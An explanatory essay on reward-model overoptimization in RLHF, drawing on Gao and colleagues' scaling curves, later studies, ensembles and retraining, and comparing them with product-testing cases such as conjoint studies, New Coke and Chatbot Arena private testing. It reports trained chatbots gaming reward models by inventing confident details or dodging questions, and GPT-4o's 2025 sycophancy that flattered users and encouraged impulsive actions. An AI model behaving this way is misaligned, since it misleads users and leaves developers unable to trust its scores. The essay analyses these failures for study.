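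The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the initial gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly further optimization eats into it. Each method has its own fitted values. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the strength of the KL penalty, which goes by the same letter.)

For example, if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-n sampling, the gain peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)=2$ and falls to zero at $d=\alpha/\beta=4$.

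| $d$ | KL divergence | Answers sampled | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

Sampling 22,000 answers gives no better result than sampling six, but a developer who looked only at the reward model's scores would see steady improvement throughout the table.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. That is a fairly strong test, but 60,000 samples correspond to a $d$ of only about 3.2, and the last row of the table goes beyond anything they measured.

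For reinforcement learning, the true reward peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. With invented values of $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.2$, this is about 4.5, where the divergence is 20 nats and the true reward is 0.9. With best-of-n sampling, a developer would have to sample more than a billion answers per prompt to get that far from the original model. In the experiments, it took far more divergence to improve or worsen the answers with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n sampling. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using divergence to compare different methods.

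Reward models performed better when they were larger or trained on more data, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The size of the language model had little effect on when the decline began. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started from better answers, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

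Gao and colleagues connect the results to Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." They attribute part of the gap between predicted and true reward to selection on noise, as in the example with normal errors. Such noise can't make true reward fall, so they expect the decline to come mainly from answers outside the range of the training data.

### Limits of a synthetic judge

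In this experiment, the gold model's scores define quality, so flattery counts as quality if the gold model scores it highly. The curves therefore measure the gap between a reward model and its labels, but not any gap between the labels and what people need. The evidence on missed errors and rewarded agreement suggests that this second gap can be large.

The synthetic labels were also more consistent than human ones, because the gold model's labels never contradict each other. Reward models trained on real choices learn from raters who disagree, which probably makes these models easier to exploit. The small reward models also had the same architecture as the gold model, so they may have made some of the same errors. An answer that both scored too highly would have counted as a good one.

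Gao and colleagues used language models from the GPT-3 series, which they considered too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They warn that their curves may not hold for systems that can. Current chatbots are far more capable, so the exact shape of the curves matters less than the general finding that a predicted score can keep rising after true quality has peaked.

### How far to move from the starting model

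The usual remedy is the KL penalty in the RLHF objective. Gao and colleagues varied its strength and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. Training with a penalty stopped at a shorter distance, but the answers were no better than those from an unpenalized run at the same distance. The penalty therefore worked like early stopping. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

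Stopping early helps only if the developer knows when to stop, and the reward model's scores don't show where the peak is. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, estimate how far a given amount of data allows a policy to move. They treat the quality of each possible answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons, a developer learns about at most $2M$ answers, of which a share $p$ might suit a given prompt. The best of these can only be so far above average. A policy that stays within a divergence of $K$ also has a limit on its gain, and the two limits together give

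$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

A developer should therefore set $K$ at roughly $\log(pM)$, since a smaller $K$ would miss improvements and a larger one would risk optimizing errors. Suppose there are 100,000 comparisons and 1% of the answers suit any given prompt. The recommended divergence is then $\log 1{,}000 \approx 6.9$ nats, which corresponds to about 2,700 samples. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises it to 9.2 nats but increases the achievable gain by only about 15%.

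The independence assumption is unrealistic, since a reward model uses the text to generalize from answers that people compared to answers that they didn't. The share $p$ accounts for this only crudely. Even so, the square-root-logarithmic formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in results in experiments by Aouad and colleagues, which used a judge with 70 billion parameters, reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. More data allows more optimization, but the benefit of each additional comparison shrinks quickly.

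### What current reward models teach

With a KL penalty in place, true quality may level off instead of collapsing. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama models against reward models built on the same two families. Each run lasted 600 steps and scored about 300,000 answers. Two larger reward models were the gold judges, and language models from a separate family agreed with the judges' preferences about 85% of the time.

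The researchers measured how much of the rise in predicted reward was real. Write $\Delta z_p$ for the rise in the reward model's score and $\Delta z_g$ for the rise in the gold score, both in standard deviations. The unsupported share is

$$1-\frac{\Delta z_g}{\Delta z_p}$$

In one run, the unsupported share rose from 7% after 50 steps to 39% by step 600. The gold score peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat while the predicted score kept climbing. Across all the runs, the gold score never fell more than 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. Wang and colleagues attribute this small decline to the penalty, and the gold score did fall further in an exploratory run with a weaker penalty than in runs with stronger ones.

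A flat average can hide large changes in behavior. The researchers asked each model about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist, and counted how often it made up details. They also asked ordinary factual questions:

| Language model | Reward model | Unsupported share | Invents details | Leaves factual questions unanswered | Answers them correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Before RL | – | 83% | 10% | 41% |
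| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 97% | 10% | 35% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 17% | 67% | 21% |
| Llama | Before RL | – | 95% | 21% | 35% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 100% | 10% | 30% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% | 30% | 98% | 2% |

The Qwen reward model gave extra points for confident details. The Llama reward model gave higher scores to answers that looked diligent, such as an explanation of how to look something up. Models trained against it stopped inventing things but also stopped answering. Both reward models were trained on the same comparisons and were equally accurate on held-out pairs, so a developer could not have predicted from their accuracy which of these two chatbots to expect.

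The paper's table shows that both models invented details most of the time before reinforcement learning, and almost always after training against the Qwen reward model. This is a milder change than the abstract suggests in saying that policies "learn to fabricate" details.

The tendency to follow a user's wrong suggestion hardly changed, although neither reward model penalized it. Wang and colleagues conclude that training amplifies flaws that raise the reward score but has little effect on flaws that merely go unpenalized. The models were small, with one to two billion parameters, and the judges were again synthetic, so the effects may differ in size in commercial chatbots.

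Other tests suggest that a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a poor guide to the results of training against it. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compares eight strong reward models whose benchmark scores ranged from 55.5 to 68.5. After reinforcement learning against them, the language models' results differed by only 1.2 points, and the highest came from the reward model with the lowest benchmark score. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that reward models that reason in writing before giving a score do better than others in validation tests, but often do worse once a policy trains against them. It also reports that direct preference optimization, which has no separate reward model, deteriorates similarly when the policy moves too far from its starting point.

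### Searching for the highest-scoring answer

Researchers can also search directly for the text a reward model scores highest, without using a language model. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this for ten leading public reward models in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They gave each model the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every possible one-token answer. A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol, and each model's vocabulary has roughly 128,000 to 256,000 of them.

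One small reward model ranked "LOVE" first, with "sonder", an obscure word coined in 2012, close behind. Another from the same developer ranked "freedom" first. Some reward models gave very low scores to words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suspect these words appeared mostly in rejected answers in the training data. If so, the reward models learned to penalize words that merely accompanied offensive text.

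The researchers compared the reward models' rankings with a ranking of about 7,500 people, things and concepts by volunteers on a website. Five of the ten reward models ranked "Unconditional love" as the greatest, while one chose "Sports bra" and another chose the book title "Gödel, Escher, Bach". On a scale where 0 means no relation between two rankings and 1 means the same order, the reward models' rankings averaged 0.29 with the volunteers' ranking and 0.55 with each other. The volunteers were not a representative sample, and they saw pictures and could look up more information, so some of the gap may come from how the comparison was made.

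Testing every longer answer would take too long, so the researchers used a program that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. For the small reward model that gave a high score to "LOVE", the best single token scored 4.6. A three-token answer of two asterisks, "LIFE" and a period scored 9.4, though people would not find it twice as good. When the researchers asked for the worst thing ever, one of the highest-scoring answers ended with "This famous response WINS!"

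A chatbot would rarely write such strings, because the original model gives them almost no probability and the KL penalty discourages training from raising it. The search therefore reveals errors in a reward model without showing which ones training will reach. But training could exploit these errors if a developer turned the penalty off and let it search freely for the highest-scoring answer.

### Ensembles and softer selection

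If reward models make different mistakes, a developer can train several and distrust answers that they score differently. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) tested this with five reward models trained on the same data from different random starting points. One version used the lowest of the five scores as an answer's reward, and another used the average score minus a penalty for disagreement.

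Here is a hypothetical example with three reward models:

| | Scores | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 3.0, 2.8, 0.4 | 2.07 | 0.4 |
| Answer B | 2.0, 1.9, 2.1 | 2.00 | 1.9 |

Averaging the scores favors answer A, which two of the three reward models may be overrating. Using each answer's lowest score favors answer B, but it would also reject an excellent answer that one reward model scored too low.

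Coste and colleagues used a synthetic judge like the one in the 2022 experiments, but in some runs they flipped 25% of its labels to imitate disagreement between people. With best-of-n sampling of up to 12,500 answers, both cautious methods prevented any decline in the gold score. With reinforcement learning, the methods reduced the decline, and adding a small KL penalty removed it without noticeably lowering the final quality. Without an ensemble, the penalty had to be 20 times as strong, which did noticeably lower the final quality.

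An ensemble can't catch an error that all its members share. If all three reward models in the example overrated answer A, their lowest score would also be too high. Reward models that start from the same pretrained language model tend to make the same mistakes, according to earlier work cited by Wang and colleagues. The five in this experiment differed only in their random starting points and the order of their data. Mixing model families might help more. But Christian and colleagues tested ten reward models from two families and several developers, and the models' rankings were still more similar to each other than to the volunteers'.

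Developers who use best-of-n sampling can also search less aggressively by drawing an answer at random, with better odds for higher scores, instead of always taking the top one. In an experiment by Aminian and colleagues, always taking the top answer gave less safe results as the number of samples grew when the reward model was weak. Softer selection reduced this decline. Their strong reward model was ArmoRM, which was evidently good at choosing among a chatbot's ordinary answers despite odd rankings elsewhere, such as ranking "Gödel, Escher, Bach" as the greatest thing ever.

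### Fresh labels on new answers

Penalties and ensembles keep training away from answers that the reward model may misjudge, while fresh human labels correct the misjudgment. In the length example, the developer would train for a while, show people the new 300- and 500-word answers, and refit the reward model on their choices. The reward model would then learn that people like answers less as they grow beyond 300 words. This restores part of the product-testing cycle, in which a company changes a recipe and has people taste the result before changing it again.

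Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to estimate the benefit. Suppose a developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each. Every round contributes $\frac{d}{k}\big(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\big)$, so the total is

$$d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

which is $\beta d\log k$ more than a single round would give. With the earlier values of $\alpha=0.5$, $\beta=0.2$ and $d\approx 4.5$, four rounds raise the true reward from 0.9 to 2.1. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four, so each extra round is worth less than the one before.

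This calculation assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that distances add up from round to round. It can't hold for very large $k$, because the predicted gain grows without limit as $k$ increases. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* does report that retraining on updated feedback slows overoptimization, with diminishing gains over successive rounds.

A developer can check a random sample of answers during training instead of waiting for the end of a round. Wang and colleagues simulated this by replacing the reward model's score with the gold score for some answers, and deducting a penalty if the original score was much too high. They kept the expected penalty constant, so rarer checks carried larger penalties. Checking 20% of answers instead of 2% improved the trained model's win rate by about 4 points, while rare checks with severe penalties were hardly better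 than no checks. If people did the checking, 20% of a 300,000-answer run would require 60,000 judgments. A developer would probably have to check fewer answers or use a larger model as the checker, which would make errors of its own.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

New feedback helps only if it measures what the developer wants. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered and agreed with users too much. The company published two accounts of what went wrong.

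OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback, which produced answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous." OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Like the raters in earlier experiments, users who click these buttons sometimes favor an answer because it agrees with them.

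The new version did well in the automated tests before release and in A/B tests, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with other users'. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but none of the formal tests before release measured sycophancy. The company released the new version because it gave the favorable test results more weight than the testers' impressions.

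The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had changed the model's system prompt in response to what it had seen. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

Overoptimization of a reward model is only one possible explanation. In the synthetic experiments, the predicted score rose while the judge's own score stalled or fell. Here, real users tried the new version and apparently liked it, so the training may have raised their immediate approval as intended. The mistake would then be treating that approval as the goal. The A/B tests were also a weak safeguard against this error because they measured thumbs-up ratings, among other things. A model that had learned to get thumbs-up ratings by agreeing with people would probably get more of them in the test.

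OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no figures for the effect of each change, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs data contributed. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when A/B tests look good. In its first account, OpenAI also planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is closer to a repeat purchase than a thumbs-up is, but it takes longer to measure.

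## Whether product development faces the same optimization problem

Product companies also use fitted models to search for what people will like, sometimes among billions of possibilities. Market researchers have done this since the late 1970s, when they began using conjoint studies to choose which products a company should sell. This is a close counterpart to training against a reward model, so it counts against the strongest form of the third objection to the consumer-product analogy, which is that product work has no such counterpart.

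### Searching 147 billion product lines

A company whose customers have different tastes usually wants a line of several products. *Optimizing Product Line Designs* (Belloni, Freund and colleagues, 2005) compared ways of choosing such a line, using a conjoint study for Timbuk2, a bag maker planning a range of laptop bags. The researchers had 324 business students each compare 16 pairs of bags, and estimated every student's part-worths. Six features with two levels each and seven prices gave $2^6 \times 7 = 448$ possible bags, and there are about 147 billion ways to pick five of them.

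A line's score is what Timbuk2 would earn from it after costs if each student chose the bag with the highest total part-worth from that line and three competing bags. The best possible line earned $13,739, and lines of five bags picked at random earned 59% of that on average.

Part-worths are estimates, so a search could pick a line that only looks good because of errors in them. To test this, Belloni and colleagues treated the original part-worths as the truth and made 20 noisy copies, with errors about as large as the uncertainty in the original estimates. They searched for the best line using each noisy copy and then calculated what that line would earn with the true part-worths. Here are four of the seven search methods they compared:

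| Search method | Lines scored per run | Earnings using true part-worths | Earnings using noisy part-worths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one feature at a time | 1,000 | 96.6% of the best | 92.8% |
| Swap whole bags | 7,788 | 100% | 97.2% |
| Genetic algorithm | 41,000 | 99.6% | 97.6% |
| Simulated annealing | 290,000 | 100% | 97.9% |

The genetic algorithm combines features from the best lines found so far. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse line to avoid getting stuck. The noise reduced every method's performance by a few percent, but the methods that searched most still found the best lines. Simulated annealing scored about as many candidates as the reward models in Wang and colleagues' experiments, where predicted reward kept climbing after true quality had stopped improving.

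The noisy part-worths did less damage for at least two reasons. Their errors averaged zero, so the noise did not consistently favor any feature. The search also used only features and prices within the range that the students had judged, though it could combine them in new ways. Belloni and colleagues warn that their results may not hold if the part-worths have systematic errors. The "true" part-worths in their test were also estimates, which made them a synthetic standard like Gao and colleagues' gold reward model, and nobody checked whether customers would have bought the bags.

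Systematic errors can come from choosing the wrong type of model. In *Robust Product Line Design*, Bertsimas and Mišić (2016) compared models that make different assumptions about how customers choose. A product line designed for one model could earn up to 37% less if another model was right. When only the model's parameters were uncertain, the worst-case loss was as high as 23%. Both figures are for the least favorable model considered, so they don't show a company's expected loss.

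Their remedy is to list the models that could plausibly be right and pick the product line with the highest worst-case predicted revenue across them. When parameters were uncertain, this improved worst-case revenue by up to 14%. This is the same idea as scoring an answer by the lowest of several reward models' scores, and it has a similar drawback. Wang and Gutierrez (2022), in *Robust Product Line Design by Protecting the Downside While Minding the Upside*, point out that designing for the worst case can mean missing substantial opportunities.

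### The optimizer's curse

A taste test probably overrates its winner, just as a reward model probably overrates the highest-scoring of many answers. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this happens even when no individual estimate is biased.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that, with unbiased estimates, the option with the highest estimate (the winner) is not underrated on average. The winner's estimate is at least as high as that of the option with the highest true value (the best option), and its true value is no higher. The winner's error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's error. Because the estimates are unbiased, the best option's error averages zero, so the winner's error averages zero or more.

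The overestimate grows with the number of options. If all the options are equally good, the one that looks best of three is overestimated by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error, and the one that looks best of ten by 1.54. Real differences between the options reduce the overestimate, though by less than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, their original article gave an average overestimate of 0.22. Their 2007 correction raised it to 0.54, after a reader's comment led them to an error in their simulation.

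Suppose the true average liking of a crisp company's prototypes varies with a standard deviation of 0.3 points on the nine-point scale. The test error also has a standard deviation of 0.3 points, as it would with 36 tasters whose individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.8. Test results then vary with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.3^2+0.3^2} \approx 0.42$. The best of 10 prototypes scores $1.54 \times 0.42 \approx 0.65$ points above average. Half of that lead, about 0.33 points, is error, because true liking and error vary equally. The best of 1,000 scores about 1.38 points above average, and the test overrates it by about 0.69.

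As with chatbot answers, the best of 1,000 is still a better choice than the best of 10. Its true liking is 0.69 points above average, compared with 0.33.

The company can get an unbiased estimate by giving the winner to 36 new tasters. Their errors didn't affect which prototype won, so on average they will rate the best of 10 at its true 0.33 points above average. The retest corrects the estimate but leaves the company with the same crisp. More tasters in the first round would also help the company choose a better one. With 144 tasters per prototype, the error falls to 0.15 points. The test then overrates the best of 10 by about 0.10 points, and its true lead rises to 0.41.

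Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with what the company knew beforehand. In this example, with 36 tasters for each prototype, the company would halve every prototype's measured lead. That doesn't change the ranking, but it can when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose prototype A leads the average by 0.8 points in a test with nine tasters, and prototype B leads by 0.5 in a test with 36. With nine tasters, the error has a standard deviation of 0.6 points, so the company should count only $0.3^2/(0.3^2+0.6^2) = 20\%$ of A's lead, or 0.16 points. It should count half of B's, or 0.25, and choose B.

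Selecting from noisy tests therefore doesn't by itself make the chosen product worse, at least when the errors are about equally large for every prototype. As with reward models, a decline is more likely when a company uses a fitted model to predict results outside the range it tested. In the yogurt study in the first section, the estimated gain from raising the fruit content from 10% to 20% was 0.9. An analyst who assumed that the gain would continue at the same rate would predict a gain of 4.5 from raising it from 10% to 60%. That prediction would be wrong because the product would be closer to jam than yogurt, and the company would discover the error when somebody tasted the first batch.

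### New Coke and the wrong question

A company can also test the actual product on plenty of people and still be misled. In April 1985, Coca-Cola replaced its cola with a sweeter recipe that had beaten the old one in large taste tests. Many customers were furious, and in July the company brought the old recipe back as Coca-Cola Classic.

The optimizer's curse is a poor explanation, because the company did not pick the highest scorer from a thousand recipes. The tests may have accurately measured which drink people preferred when they tasted it. But the company also withdrew a drink that people had bought for years, and a taste test doesn't measure how they will feel about losing it. Some critics add that a sweeter drink has an advantage in a small sample that it may lose over a whole can.

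Retesting the recipe on new tasters would not have revealed the mistake, because they would have answered the same question. The closest AI parallel is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which did well in tests with real users because those tests rewarded immediate approval. Both companies learned more from the public reaction than from their tests and restored the earlier version.

### Foods that people eat too much of

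Customers complained about New Coke, but they may not notice when a product is bad for them. Food companies can adjust sugar, salt, fat and texture until people like a product as much as possible, and critics blame such foods for overeating. If the critics are right, food companies also overoptimize, because people like the products more while their health gets worse.

The best-known experiment supports only part of this account. In *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019), 20 adults lived in a research hospital for four weeks. They spent two weeks eating ultra-processed foods (industrial products such as packaged snacks and ready meals) and two weeks eating unprocessed foods, in random order. The meals offered were matched for calories, sugar, fat, salt and fiber, and people could eat as much as they liked. According to *Consuming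 an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, a later analysis of the same trial, they ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet. They gained 0.9 kg on that diet and lost 0.9 kg on the unprocessed one.

But another reanalysis, *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?*, reports that participants rated the two diets as equally pleasant and equally familiar. The trial is therefore weak evidence that people overate because the food tasted better.

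Other properties of the food could explain the difference. *Toward a science-based classification of processed foods to support meaningful research* notes that, excluding drinks, the ultra-processed diet had 1.36 calories per gram and the unprocessed diet had 1.09, so the same weight of food would have provided about 25% more calories on the ultra-processed diet. How fast people can eat a food also matters. *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, a 2025 trial with 41 people, compared two ultra-processed diets that participants liked equally. Participants ate 365 fewer calories a day on the diet that took longer to eat, after adjustment for how much they liked each meal. Liking affected how much people ate, but it could not explain the difference between the diets.

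It is also unclear whether ultra-processed foods are more pleasant in general. *From scarcity to ultra-processed foods* (2026) explains that people can rate only a limited number of foods at a time, which makes an overall comparison difficult. The evidence on weight is limited too. *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk* (2026) describes trials lasting two days to eight weeks. In the longest, 55 people on diets based on British healthy-eating guidelines lost about 1% of their weight eating ultra-processed foods and 2% eating minimally processed ones.

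These trials tested finished foods, not how companies designed them, so they can't show that optimization caused the extra eating. They do show that a food can have an important effect that hedonic ratings don't capture. If a company kept whichever recipe people ate most of, it could end up selling food that makes people gain weight, and its taste panels would report nothing wrong. Repeat sales wouldn't reveal the problem either, because people who eat more of a snack also buy more of it. Similarly, if a chatbot kept people talking by agreeing with them, neither user ratings nor repeat use would reveal a problem.

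### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

AI developers sometimes work much like a crisp company, making a few versions of a model and letting the public choose. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena let some companies test several models under false names before publishing one. Meta had 27 private variants on the site shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the leaderboard.

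The Arena score is a rescaled Bradley–Terry score estimated from a limited number of votes, so it contains noise. A company that releases the highest-scoring of 27 variants therefore benefits from the optimizer's curse. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1069 and 1052. A 17-point lead corresponds to winning only about 52% of votes, but the leaderboard is so crowded that four other models ranked between the two copies.

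They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059. The uncertainty intervals overlap slightly, so part of the 38-point gap could be noise, and the rest would be a real difference in how much voters liked them.

Singh and colleagues also simulated the benefit of submitting many variants, but their paper gives inconsistent estimates of the gain, about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary box and about 50 points from 20 in the main text. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which operates Chatbot Arena, replies that the numbers in the original plot are unrelated to the site. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the researchers chose the width of the bell curve from which the simulation drew scores, and that this width determined the result. It reports a simulation with 50 identical variants in which score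 differences were negligible, about a tenth of what Singh and colleagues claimed.

The experiment with identical copies allows a rough independent estimate of how much picking the best variant inflates its score. The copies' scores had margins of about 21 points on either side. If these are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical variants would score about 22 points too high. That is well below 100 but about the same as the gap between the two copies. With six times as many votes per variant, the best of 50 would score only about 10 points too high, close to what the technical note describes. Both sides could therefore be right if they have different numbers of votes in mind.

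The operators also defended their policy by saying, "We only publish the score for the model they release publicly." The programmer Simon Willison, who quotes this on his blog, replies that this defense misses the main problem, because a company can still use the private scores to decide which model to release. Fresh votes after the release would remove the part of the advantage that comes from noise, as a retest does for a crisp, but not the part that comes from having tried 27 versions when a competitor tried one.

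Choosing a better-liked version is ordinary product development, and the released model may be the one voters like best. But it may be better only for Arena voters. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues trained a model on different amounts of Arena data. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test built from Arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. A snack company could similarly learn to please the regulars on its taste panel without making a better snack.

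### Five differences

Product companies thus face noisy selection, uncertain fitted models and tests that measure the wrong thing. The table compares how they search with how AI developers do. Its middle column describes the laptop-bag study, and its last column describes the experiments by Wang and colleagues.

| | Taste-testing crisps | Optimizing a line of bags | Training against a reward model |
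|---|---|---|---|
| Number of candidates | About ten | 290,000 lines scored | About 300,000 answers scored |
| Freedom of design | Recipes the factory can make | Fixed levels of seven attributes | Almost any text |
| Judge | People who eat the crisp | Fitted part-worths | Fitted reward model |
| Speed | A new batch for each change | Under three minutes of computing, then production | 600 updates in one run |
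| Physical limits | Ingredients and equipment | Materials and cost | Almost none |

A large number of candidates does not by itself prevent a good result. The bag search scored nearly as many candidates as the training run and still found good product lines. Relying on a fitted predictor is not unusual either, since conjoint analysts do so whenever they recommend a product that nobody has seen.

A more important difference is how freely the design can vary. The bag search could vary only seven attributes, within the range of levels that the students had judged. A chatbot can change the length, tone, claims and layout of its answers all at once, which can take them outside the range where the reward model is reliable.

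Speed makes this worse. The bag company runs one search and picks one line. In training, the chatbot changes after each update and then writes the next batch of answers, so an error that the reward model scores highly can lead to more answers that exploit it. Speed can also help, because a company can quickly undo a bad update. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o within about a day, whereas Bertsimas and Mišić note that companies choose product lines infrequently and can't easily reverse the decision.

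A product search is constrained because some designs are physically impossible and most improvements cost money. The bag search maximized earnings after costs, so a feature that customers barely wanted was not worth adding. By contrast, an extra paragraph costs a chatbot developer almost nothing. The KL penalty in RLHF discourages extreme answers, but it measures how unusual an answer is for the original model, and that has little to do with whether a reader would want it.

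A company can also check its predictions about a physical product, because somebody has to make a sample that others can try before the company makes a million. Retesting one crisp takes 36 tasters. Having 36 people read each of 300,000 model answers would take 10.8 million readings, and users would still receive new answers that nobody had checked.

Product work therefore does have analogues of training against a reward model, but none of the product cases above has all of its features. This training combines a nearly unrestricted search with a fitted predictor, repeats the search hundreds of times, and produces items that people use before anyone has judged them. The difference comes from how the search works, so a product company that searched the same way could face the same problem. For example, an online shop that generated a new advertisement for every visitor and trained the generator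 on predicted appeal would have nearly the same problem as a chatbot developer, whatever it sold.
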